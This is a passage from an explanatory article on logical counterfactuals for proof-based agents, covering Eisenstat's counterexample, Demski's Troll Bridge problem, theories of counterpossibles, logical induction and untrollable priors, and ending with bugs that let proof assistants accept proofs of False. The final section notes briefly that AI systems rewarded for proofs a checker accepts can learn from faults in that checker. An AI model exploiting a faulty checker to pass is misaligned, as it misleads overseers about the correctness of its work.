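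4. PA with this supposition has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so PA refutes the supposition.

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, "if A() = 1, then U() ≠ 0". If PA were inconsistent, the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would return 1 and get 0. To rule this out, PA would have to prove its own consistency.

Only one of the two opposite conditionals therefore has a proof, so it counts as correct under the conjecture, however one defines "much shorter". The conjecture also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent returned 1. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure what would happen in that case and give some probability to both payoffs, but the conjecture gives a definite answer, which is the less plausible of the two.

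The example also works when both conditionals have proofs. Suppose the agent searches only proofs up to some length n. The misleading conditional has a short proof, whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", but only with a proof longer than n, because the agent would have acted on a shorter one. The long proof traces the agent's run to show that it returns 2, so the conditional with the sensible payoff is the one proved vacuously.

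Eisenstat locates the fault in step 2, which infers from the agent's action that its proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference runs from effect to cause. It is valid in logic, but someone who asks what would happen if the agent returned 1 does not usually mean to change the result of the search. Theories of causation handle this with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To predict the effects of an action, one deletes the arrows that lead into it and follows those that lead out. Eisenstat points out that logic has no good counterpart to this operation.

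*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a repair that its author developed with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop. It adds the true sentence "PA is consistent" to the premises, alongside "A() = 1". For Eisenstat's programs, these premises contradict each other, so by explosion they prove every sentence. The method then gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if its proof is much shorter than the proof of its negation. "U() = 10" follows from the premises in a few lines, while the proof of "U() = 0" is longer because it uses Gödel's theorem, so the repaired method sensibly favors "U() = 10".

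The scores are informative only if the contradiction takes a long time to reach. A mathematician can say a lot about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, because refuting that premise takes a very long proof. If the premise is 0 = 1, every sentence and its negation have short proofs. Eisenstat also found a counterexample to the repaired conjecture. He later said the counterexample wasn't deep, since it is easy to construct statements that are hard to evaluate. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless built conditionals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, using a generalised notion of probability.

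### Crossing the bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) turned Eisenstat's abstract example into a story. Demski attributes all the results to Eisenstat and thinks that the story came from Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll underneath will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. Crossing safely pays 10, the explosion costs 10, and staying off the bridge pays 0. In the first version, the troll's test is whether PA is inconsistent:

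```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return −10
    if A() = cross: return 10
    return 0

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = cross, then U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "if A() = stay, then U() = 10": return stay
    if PA proves "if A() = cross, then U() = 0": return cross
    if PA proves "if A() = stay, then U() = 0": return stay
    return stay
```

Let K be the sentence "if A() = cross, then U() = −10". PA proves K as follows:

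| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □K | supposition |
| 2 | A() = cross | supposition |
| 3 | PA proves that crossing leads to 10, or that it leads to 0. | from line 2, since the agent crosses only if it finds such a proof |
| 4 | □(A() ≠ cross) | from lines 1 and 3, since U() has only one value |
| 5 | □□(A() = cross → U() = 10) | from line 4, by the vacuous conditional and internal necessitation |
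| 6 | □(A() = cross) | from line 5 and the agent's first test |
| 7* | □⊥ | from lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | U() = −10 | from lines 2 and 7 and the universe program |
| 9 | □K → K | from lines 1 to 8, by conditional proof |
| 10 | K | from line 9, by Löb's theorem |

The asterisk marks the line where the agent, reasoning in PA, infers that PA is inconsistent. The agent has supposed that it crosses even though PA proves that crossing is bad, and it would do that only if PA were inconsistent. Löb's theorem then removes the supposition that K is provable, so PA proves that crossing leads to the explosion.

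If PA is consistent, the agent stays off the bridge and gets 0. If PA is inconsistent, the agent's first test succeeds, as every search for a proof would, and it crosses and gets −10. PA can follow both parts of this reasoning, so it proves

A() = cross ↔ □⊥.

Adding "A() = cross" to PA therefore gives a theory with the same theorems as PA*, the consistent but unsound theory that has "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom. When the agent works out what would follow from crossing, it is in effect reasoning in PA*.

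K is not a vacuous conditional, because to refute "A() = cross", PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The protection against spurious proofs has worked as intended, but the agent still has a theorem that makes the better action look worse.

In this version, Demski objects to how the agent evaluates crossing, but not to its choice, since an agent that acts only on proofs cannot cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own theory. The agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, when one would expect it to be unsure what would happen. It also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing.

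Demski compares the problem to the Smoking Lesion, a standard puzzle about evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. In the puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, so the theory appears to recommend against it, although abstaining would not prevent cancer. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. He argues that the likeness is more than superficial, because proof-based agents and evidential decision theory both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows and working out what follows.

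### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent that uses probabilities might be expected to cross if it considers an inconsistency unlikely. The second version of the problem shows that it doesn't. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to every sentence its theory proves and 0 to every sentence its theory refutes. It chooses as follows:

- If crossing has probability 0, cross.
- If staying has probability 0, stay.
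- Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The probability-0 rules are a version of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

Suppose the theory proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses. If crossing had a positive probability, its expected utility would be −10, and the agent would have stayed for 0 instead. So crossing had probability 0, which means the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. The theory therefore proves that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent stays.

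The size of the loss makes almost no difference. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if the loss from an explosion were only 0.000001. With a possible gain of 10, refusing would be the better choice only if the agent were more than 99.99999 per cent sure that crossing would cause an explosion. The agent never makes this calculation, because the proof makes it certain of the explosion, whatever probability it would otherwise have given to crossing for a bad reason. If it had crossed because the odds looked good, it would have received 10.

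The agent described here knows every consequence of its axioms, which no real agent does. According to Demski, the result requires only that the agent respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. A reader objected that if "provable" means provable in PA, an agent that has not yet found the proof may cross for ordinary reasons, so the argument fails. The reader added that if it means "found by the agent", only finitely many sentences are provable, and the usual form of Löb's theorem does not apply. Demski replied that the bounded version of the theorem can fill the gap but needs further assumptions, and that a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof.

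### Learning from experience

In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as random exploration, since that isn't crossing for a good reason either. The agent therefore can't learn that the bridge is safe by occasionally crossing at random. Demski defends the change by arguing that random exploration serves much the same purpose as the chicken rule.

The argument is then much the same as before. If the theory proves that crossing is bad, the agent crosses only when it is exploring or when crossing has probability 0, and either way the bridge blows up.

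An agent that uses logical induction learns probabilities for mathematical sentences over time. It may cross the bridge safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each deliberate crossing and apparently learning that crossing is safe, but it is predicted to stop crossing once it finds the proof. Demski states this result without giving the proof, so it is less well supported than the results for the other agents.

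A learning program that does no logical reasoning can also end up avoiding the bridge if the troll punishes its experiments. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski does not count this as a real Troll Bridge, because such a program crosses if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, whereas a real Troll Bridge makes the agent refuse whatever its initial beliefs. If the troll also punished anyone who crossed without a record of successful crossings, no agent could build up such a record, and every agent would fail. That failure would not reveal a mistake in the agent's reasoning, because the agent would have no better option.

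### Whether the refusal is reasonable

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was right. One summarised its reasoning this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, and that the sacrifice will therefore fail. The player should instead first work out what the move leads to, without assuming that making it is a sign of incompetence.

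The reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to avoid moves that demand skill. Demski agreed and narrowed his claim. He said that expecting to play badly after a move is sensible if the move looks bad for some independent reason, but not if it looks bad only because one expects to play badly after it.

He also conceded that the proof-based agent might have an independent reason not to cross. It never acts without a proof of the result, and it cannot prove that the bridge is safe, so it could cross only if something had gone wrong. Its refusal is therefore defensible. The remaining criticism is that the agent is certain of an explosion when it should regard the result of crossing as unknown.

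The probabilistic agent has no such excuse, because it is supposed to take risks when the odds are good. The only reason to think its crossing would be a sign of bad reasoning is the circular proof. The stronger conclusion, that the agent makes a mistake that leaves it worse off, therefore depends on the probabilistic version.

Another reader argued that an observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its theory is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent should not make the same inference when deciding whether to cross. Demski agreed entirely.

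A third defence was that an agent using PA has to leave open the possibility that PA is inconsistent, so it has no grounds for denying that one of its own actions could make PA inconsistent. A ball that both stopped and kept rolling would show that PA was inconsistent, and so would an agent that did what PA had proved it wouldn't do. Demski answered that PA proves "not both P and not-P" for every sentence P, so the agent is certain that the world is consistent even though it doubts that PA is. He objected that the agent expects an explosion only because of a proof that depends on that expectation, and that this reasoning leads to poor results. He did not find it absurd in itself that an agent might affect PA's consistency by defying a proof.

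### The default action and the order of the suppositions

Stuart Armstrong objected that the result seems to depend on the last line of the agent's program. If the agent crosses by default, crossing no longer implies that it found a proof, and line 3 of the argument appears to fail. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. He added that the troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent reaches the last line of its program, though he had not checked this variant in detail.

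The default makes no difference for the program shown above. PA easily proves that staying leads to 0, so the agent never gets past its fourth test, and PA can prove this too. Demski made the same point against a more general program that Armstrong had proposed, and Armstrong agreed. The default matters for Eisenstat's shorter program of 2015, which makes only one test. If that program returned 1 by default, it would always return 1, and would get 10 if PA is consistent.

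Armstrong then found a gap in the proof. Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then supposes that K is provable, and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. This step is not valid in general, because one cannot infer "if P, then Q" from "if P, then □Q → Q". For example, let P be the sentence □Q → Q. The second conditional is then trivially true, and the inference would yield (□Q → Q) → Q for every Q. When Q is ⊥, this is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

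The proof in the table above avoids the gap by supposing □K first. Both suppositions have been discharged by line 9, which is a theorem of PA, so Löb's theorem applies to it. Demski's proof for the probabilistic agent already uses this order.

### Proofs that pass through "PA is inconsistent"

One reader also objected that nobody should trust a proof once it reaches □⊥. The reader argued that if PA is consistent, the proof has supposed something impossible, and if PA is inconsistent, all its proofs are worthless. The reader then parodied the proof as follows. Suppose the agent crosses and PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2. Then PA is inconsistent, so 1 = 2 is "true" in PA, and by Löb's theorem crossing implies 1 = 2.

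Demski showed that the parody fails. Löb's theorem requires its suppositions to establish that 1 = 2, but they establish only that PA proves 1 = 2. The Troll Bridge proof does not have this defect because, by the rules of the problem, a proof of a contradiction in PA makes crossing lead to −10. After line 7, the argument uses the universe program, rather than explosion, to get from □⊥ to its conclusion.

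Demski also argued that one may suppose anything in a proof, even something that contradicts an earlier supposition. To prove that P implies not-not-P, one supposes P, then supposes not-P, and derives a contradiction. A ban on such suppositions would rule out this proof, and as far as he knew, even relevance logic has no such ban. An absurd supposition is normally harmless because its consequences hold only under that supposition. Here Löb's theorem makes the conclusion hold outside it, so Demski thought that anyone who finds the result unacceptable should examine that step. The reader still felt that the proof was wrong, but agreed to re-examine it.

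### Loosening the agent's respect for proofs

The proof requires the agent to act on what it proves, so making the agent less strict can block the proof. In 2022 a reader of a popular account of the problem suggested that a proof should make an agent only 99.9 per cent sure of what it will do, since every agent is fallible. Demski had already accepted in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that this kind of remedy can work, but he thought it unprincipled. Someone whose probabilities disagree with logic can be talked into a set of bets that is certain to lose money, so bringing those probabilities closer to logic ought to be an improvement, but in the Troll Bridge problem it would make the agent's decisions worse.

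Another reader suggested that the agent stop thinking when it notices that a line of thought is dangerous, or return to its state before it found the proof. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other estimates had become reliable. Returning to an earlier state may also fail, because the agent may be able to work out why it went back if it remembers doing so, or may take the same path again if it remembers nothing.

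Giving up the chicken rule would be worse still. All these versions of Troll Bridge rely on some form of the rule, but an agent without it is open to spurious proofs, which Demski considers a much more common problem. He left open the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will have to remain vulnerable to it.

By 2021 he preferred to block the step from "the theory proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent will not choose to cross". That step assumes that the agent must expect whatever its theory derives from the premise that it crosses. If the agent could still rate crossing highly despite such a proof, it might cross for an ordinary reason, and the theory could no longer infer an explosion from the crossing. Löb's theorem would then not apply, and the agent would never find a proof that crossing is bad.

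## Reasoning from an impossible premise, 2016 to 2026

An agent that takes 5 dollars when it could have had 10 may have reasoned validly. Its mistake was to use the material conditional to work out what would happen, and Troll Bridge shows that keeping the theory from refuting the available actions is only a partial repair. A better conditional would give a sensible answer to "what would I get if I took the 10?" even when the agent can prove that it will take the 5. Proving the premise false must therefore not be enough to prove the conditional. The conditional must still satisfy modus ponens, because the agent has to be right about the action it does take. A program must also be able to evaluate it.

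Demski and Garrabrant call conditionals of this kind counterlogicals. The premise "A() = 10" contradicts mathematics rather than a fact that could have been different. They note that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning.

### Possible worlds and impossible ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. The best-known analyses are Robert Stalnaker's (1968) and David Lewis's (1973). In both, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the possible worlds most like ours among those where P is true. "If I dropped this glass, it would sing" is false even if I never drop the glass, because it breaks in the most similar worlds where I do. Stalnaker, unlike Lewis, assumes there is always a single most similar world. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*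 (2025), which adds counterfactuals to a logic of what agents know over time, follows Lewis in not making this assumption.

If P is true in no possible world, both analyses make every conditional with premise P (a counterpossible) true. Lewis counts the conditional as true because no world is a counterexample to it. Stalnaker adds an absurd world in which every sentence is true and evaluates the conditional there. A deterministic program A without inputs that returns 5 does so in every possible world, so "if A() were 10, U() would be 10" and "if A() were 10, U() would be 0" are both true. An agent that compared actions by the truth of such conditionals would be no better off than with the material conditional.

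The premise can instead be about the robot that runs the program. A hardware fault could have made the robot take the 10, so this premise is possible, and in the most similar world where it happens, the robot gets 10 dollars. This solves the five-and-ten problem, but in Newcomb's problem the same method recommends taking both boxes. If a fault makes the robot take both, the predictor's copy of the program still returns 1, so the million is in its box and the robot gets 1,001,000 dollars. This is causal decision theory, which Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* describes as recommending whatever would most likely bring about good outcomes if you did it. In functional decision theory (FDT), a relative of updateless decision theory, the premise is that the program itself returns something else. That change would affect the predictor's copy too, but the premise is again impossible.

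Timothy Williamson has defended the view that all counterpossibles are true. One of his arguments is that the consequences of an impossible premise are hard to limit. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1, so a pupil who got no sums right would have got one right. He attributes the intuition that some counterpossibles are false to people's habit of automatically rejecting "if P, then not-Q" when they accept "if P, then Q". This habit works well for possible premises but fails for impossible ones.

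A programmer who agreed with Williamson could still build this habit into an agent. The agent would accept the first conditional it derived about each action and reject any later one that conflicted with it. If it first derived "if A() were 10, U() would be 10" from the universe program, it would take the 10. But its choice would depend on the order of its search, as the choices of Benson-Tilsen's agents did.

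Daniel Nolan argued in 1997 that some counterpossibles are false. He added impossible worlds, in which logical or mathematical falsehoods hold, and evaluated counterpossibles at the impossible worlds most similar to ours. His best-known example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. It seems plainly false that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Nolan suggested that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one, which leaves the truth values of ordinary counterfactuals unchanged. Later authors, including Jens Christian Bjerring in 2014, have tried to extend Lewis's semantics in a similar way.

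In one impossible world where A() = 10, the universe program works as written and pays 10, while in another it pays 0. The first world seems more like ours because it keeps the payoff rule, so "if I took the 10, I would get 10" is true and "if I took the 10, I would get 0" is false. The agent can conclude that it should take the 10.

This conclusion depends on a ranking of impossible worlds that logic does not supply. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor runs a program B, written differently from A but provably equivalent to it, and both return 1, meaning take one box. In one impossible world, A returns 2, meaning take both boxes, while B still returns 1, so the programs are no longer equivalent. In another, both return 2 and the equivalence holds. Taking both boxes yields 1,001,000 dollars in the first world and 1,000 in the second, so the agent's choice depends on how the worlds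 are ranked.

Researchers in artificial intelligence more often use structural equations, which compute each variable from others. They evaluate a hypothetical by replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) calls this the dominant approach in formal causal reasoning and notes that Lewis left his similarity relation abstract. It also describes Lewis's distinction between ordinary counterfactuals and backtracking ones, which reason from a supposed event to what must have happened earlier. Eisenstat's diagnosis of the Troll Bridge argument fits this distinction, because the argument infers from the crossing that the agent's proof search must have succeeded.

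### A relevant conditional for agents

In relevance logic, a refuted premise does not by itself establish a conditional. Armstrong (2012), in *Paraconsistency and relevance*, proposed giving updateless agents a conditional of this kind. His example is the sentence L:

"If A() = 1, then U() = 5, and if A() ≠ 1, then U() = −200."

An agent that accepts L returns 1, which makes both halves of L true, so L is self-confirming, like the sentence X in Slepnev's 2012 example. If the conditional also required a connection between premise and conclusion, returning 1 would not make the second half true. Accepting L would then no longer guarantee that L was true, and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail.

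Armstrong considered which step of the medieval argument to give up. He noted that almost nobody gives up the chaining of inferences, since a proof system is of little use if it cannot build on earlier results. He dropped disjunctive syllogism, but he proved nothing about how an agent with the new conditional would behave. If an agent has only two actions, the second premise also amounts to "A() = 2", and arithmetic may then bring back the vacuous conditional in the way described earlier.

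One commenter on *Paraconsistency and relevance* objected that nobody had explained why any particular paraconsistent logic was right for this problem, and that probability theory, not a nonclassical logic, had solved the problem of ordinary uncertainty. Another proposed reading "if A, then B" as "B is very probable given A". On this reading, "if the moon is made of cheese, then a certain man was elected president of Ecuador" is no longer acceptable. A commenter replied that the conditional probability is undefined if the moon has probability 0 of being made of cheese. Someone then suggested never assigning a probability of exactly 0. This is easy to do for the claim about the moon, but standard probability theory requires probability 0 for every logically refutable sentence.

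### A market in sentences

Probability theory does not allow a sentence to be less probable than one that implies it. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set out to relax this requirement for reasoners with limited time. Their example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without doing any calculation.

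Their method sets probabilities by means of a simulated market. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price in dollars serves as the sentence's probability. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes proofs. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each trader is a program that sees the prices and places orders. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's orders:

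| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share |

The trader pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the theorem prover has settled the two sums, the four shares are worth $4. The trader owes $1 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and nothing if it is false, so it makes at least 53 cents either way.

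A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits grow without limit. To measure these, one values its holdings under every assignment of truth values that fits the proofs published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader that computes its orders in polynomial time can exploit it. (Polynomial time means that the running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n, up to a constant factor.)

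Orders must also vary continuously with prices. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, the trader would place an order at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must neither buy nor sell at some price in between. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues uses this fact to set prices. It combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which the large trader has almost nothing to gain.

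Traders can correct the prices of sentences before anyone proves or refutes them. Suppose the theorem prover has shown that A() is either 5 or 10, but "A() = 5" costs 20 cents and "A() = 10" costs 30 cents. A trader can buy ten shares of each for 5 dollars, and the shares will be worth 10 dollars because one of the sentences must be true. Such trades push the sum of the two prices towards 1 dollar, even if running A would take years.

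The market can also learn patterns. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the only way to prove this in the theory is to run the program on each input. A fast program can still write out the claim for each input. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. They do not offer the algorithm for practical use. It is extremely slow, and no program can compute how long the market takes to learn.

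### Prices for consistency

By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor for PA comes to trust PA in a more limited sense, as these results show:

| Sentence | Its price on day n, as n grows |
|---|---|
| PA has no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols. | approaches 1 |
| Standard set theory has no proof of ⊥ with f(n) or fewer symbols. | approaches 1 |
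| The nth theory on a list of inconsistent theories is inconsistent. | approaches 1 |
| PA is consistent. | approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1 |

Here f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. The results assume that PA and set theory are consistent. In the third row, a polynomial-time program must be able to produce the list.

The first two results don't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because each sentence concerns only finitely many proofs and PA could check them all. The market becomes confident long before such a check could finish. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these two results are unimpressive by themselves, since a program could match them by presuming every theory consistent until someone found a contradiction. That program would trust an inconsistent theory for as long as it took to find the theory's shortest contradiction. The third result shows that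 a logical inductor does better on any list of the required kind, though the result sets no deadline for a particular theory.

In the fourth row, the price cannot approach 1 because PA proves neither its own consistency nor its inconsistency. If the price of "PA is inconsistent" approached 0, a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar in total, but the possible value of its shares would grow without limit because the sentence is consistent with PA.

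So the market never rules out PA*, the consistent but unsound theory with "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom, and the Troll Bridge problem remains. In the first version of the problem, PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, so crossing has a positive probability in the limit. PA also proves that crossing leads to −10, so the probability of an explosion given crossing is 1. This conditional probability is defined, but it matches the conditional that Demski criticised.

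If the market's theory is inconsistent, any prices meet the definition of a logical inductor. The theorem prover eventually publishes sentences that no assignment of truth values fits, and after that a trader's holdings cannot be valued. No trader's possible profits can then keep growing, so no trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a consistent theory when they prove the properties of logical inductors.

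### Before and after the refutation

Suppose that A returns 5, but only after a long computation, and that a market prices sentences about it while the theorem prover is still working. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that taking the 10 could lead only to a utility of 10 or 0. The prices might develop as follows:

| | Early | Later | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A() = 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
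| A() = 10 and U() = 10 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0 |
| A() = 10 and U() = 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| U() = 10, given A() = 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0/0 |
| U() = 0, given A() = 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0/0 |
| if A() = 10, then U() = 10 (material) | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
| if A() = 10, then U() = 0 (material) | 0.81 | 0.981 | 1 |

"A() = 10" is false from the start, but that alone causes no explosion, because an explosive argument needs a proof of "A() ≠ 10". Until one appears, traders can't rule out that shares in "A() = 10 and U() = 10" will pay out. They know the universe program, so they price that sentence far above "A() = 10 and U() = 0". Dividing each price by the price of "A() = 10" gives conditional probabilities of 0.95 for "U() = 10" and 0.05 for "U() = 0", which stay the same as the agent becomes less likely to take the 10. The material conditionals are much less useful. Even early on, the market prices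 "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" at 0.81, mostly because the agent probably won't take the 10.

An agent that consulted this market early would expect 9.5 from taking the 10 and would take it. If it waited until the theorem prover had refuted an action, the two combined sentences would both be worthless under every remaining assignment. Traders could not profit by correcting the sentences' relative prices, so the ratio could take any value as both prices went to 0.

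Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional probability as 1 when the premise has price 0. They call this nonstandard but convenient, and suggest the principle of explosion as a justification for readers who want one. Conditional on a refuted "A() = 10", U() = 10 and U() = 0 then both have probability 1. They also prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence yields a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added as an axiom. If the theory refutes the sentence, the enlarged theory is inconsistent and any prices count as a logical inductor for it, so the theorem doesn't help with refuted actions.

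"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) lists giving sensible answers to counterpossible questions among the desirable properties of a reasoner that is uncertain about logical facts. For example, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might answer that some elliptic curves would not be modular. Garrabrant and colleagues prove versions of twelve of the seventeen properties on their list, but call their result on counterpossibles "interesting but unclear".

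### A prior that no order of proofs can steer

A Bayesian reasoner that updates on theorems one at a time faces a further difficulty, because a "troll" who chooses the order of the proofs can control its beliefs while telling it only truths. Suppose the reasoner gives probability 1/2 to a sentence x that the theory does not decide. The troll picks a theorem y that the reasoner has not yet recognised as a theorem and to which it gives probability 1/2, whether or not x is true. "If x, then y" is also a theorem, because y is. The troll shows the reasoner a proof of this conditional without revealing that y is a theorem. The conditional excludes the case in which x is true and y is false, so the probability of x falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With two more theorems like y, it falls to 1/5 and then 1/9. Proofs of "if not-x, then y" for three further theorems bring it back to 1/2.

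Demski had proved that if a computable Bayesian prior on logic updates on the theorems themselves, a troll can push its beliefs up and down as far and as often as it likes. Updating on the fact that a sentence is provable doesn't prevent this either. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* explains that the troll stands for a bad order of proofs in the agent's own theorem prover, so it need not be a real opponent. The post tries to extend the negative result to priors that model the troll's sequence well.

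In 2018 Sam Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. One repeatedly draws sentences from a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability, discarding any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting infinite sequence. Demski had already used a similar prior. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the environment announces its proofs. When the reasoner sees a proof of φ at step n, it updates on "φ is the nth sentence in the sequence", which carries more information than φ alone.

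As long as the proofs so far leave x undecided, x might be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(x). Not-x might also be drawn next, so the probability of x is at most 1 − μ(not-x). If μ gives 0.1 to both x and not-x, no series of proofs can push the reasoner's belief in x below 0.1 or above 0.9 without proving or disproving x.

The reasoner's beliefs also converge, even about sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. The limit depends only on which sentences the environment announces, not on their order. To show this for a sentence ψ, one chooses a finite set of sentences so large that the sampling almost always reaches ψ before it draws anything outside the set. The set has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so new proofs eventually stop ruling any out, and after that the probability of ψ can hardly change.

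A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the protection is weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a probability above, say, one in a thousand. A troll can still move the reasoner's belief in any of the others across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

Eisenstat's prior can be computed to any desired accuracy because it checks only the simplest kind of consistency. According to *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, some such compromise is unavoidable, since no computable probability distribution can respect all of first-order logic. Any computable distribution must therefore put some probability on inconsistent possibilities. A reasoner that uses one gives weight to something like Nolan's impossible worlds, but only until it discovers the inconsistency. Once a proof shows that A() = 5, the untrollable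 reasoner gives "A() = 10" probability 0, and conditioning on that statement is again undefined.

### Recent proposals

*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* criticises the search for a conditional about impossible choices. It describes a robot that learns its own source code and believes it can take either action X or action Y. The robot takes X, then simulates its code and finds that the code outputs X. A world in which the same code receives the same observations and outputs Y is impossible. Supposing that the robot had different code avoids the impossibility, but one must then decide which code it would have had and what a predictor who read that code would have done.

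*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers all computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI treats its actions as inputs supplied from outside the environment, so it can evaluate any action without assuming something impossible. The paper studies a variant, joint AIXI, which assumes that the same rules generate its actions and its observations. Joint AIXI therefore has to learn about an action by conditioning on it, as evidential decision theory does. It gives every finite sequence of actions and observations a positive probability, so conditioning never involves dividing by 0, but as the earlier cosmic-ray example showed, this doesn't guarantee sensible answers. The paper proves both favourable and unfavourable results about joint AIXI, but it doesn't provide a conditional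 for actions that the agent has proved it won't take.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with agents that may be related, for instance because they run the same program. Classical game theory evaluates a change in one player's strategy by holding the others fixed. The paper replaces this assumption with a "counterfactual measure", which specifies how the other agents and the environment would respond to the change. An *embedded equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response according to this measure.

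In the paper's example, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A player who switches to defection gets 3 if the other still cooperates, but only 1 if the other switches too, so cooperation is the best response only if the measure links the two choices. The definition assumes that everyone already agrees on the measure. The right link seems clear for two copies of one program, but for programs that are only provably equivalent, or only similar, choosing the measure raises the same question as ranking impossible worlds.

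## Contradictions in working proof software, 2015 to 2026

Several proof assistants that mathematicians and engineers use every day have accepted a proof of a contradiction. AI companies train systems to write proofs by rewarding them whenever a proof assistant accepts the result, so a fault in the software can affect what these systems learn.

In a proof assistant, the user writes commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction on n" or "simplify". A large body of code turns the tactics into a complete proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step. A bug in a tactic should do no harm, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof. In Rocq and in Lean, a newer proof assistant, every proposition is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. False, which plays the role of ⊥, is a type with no objects. The rules turn an object of type False into an object of any other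 type, so once the kernel has accepted a proof of False, any other proposition can be proved in a single step.

The kernel may accept a proof of False because a bug lets through a forbidden step, or because a user has added axioms that contradict each other or the existing ones. If only the hypotheses of a single theorem contradict each other, the system stays sound, but that theorem is only vacuously true.

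### Circular definitions in Isabelle

In Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for classical higher-order logic, a definition adds an equation to the theory as an axiom. The software must make sure these equations cannot produce a contradiction. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), a history of the system, reports that constant definitions could introduce inconsistencies in an early version of Gordon's HOL, an older proof assistant.

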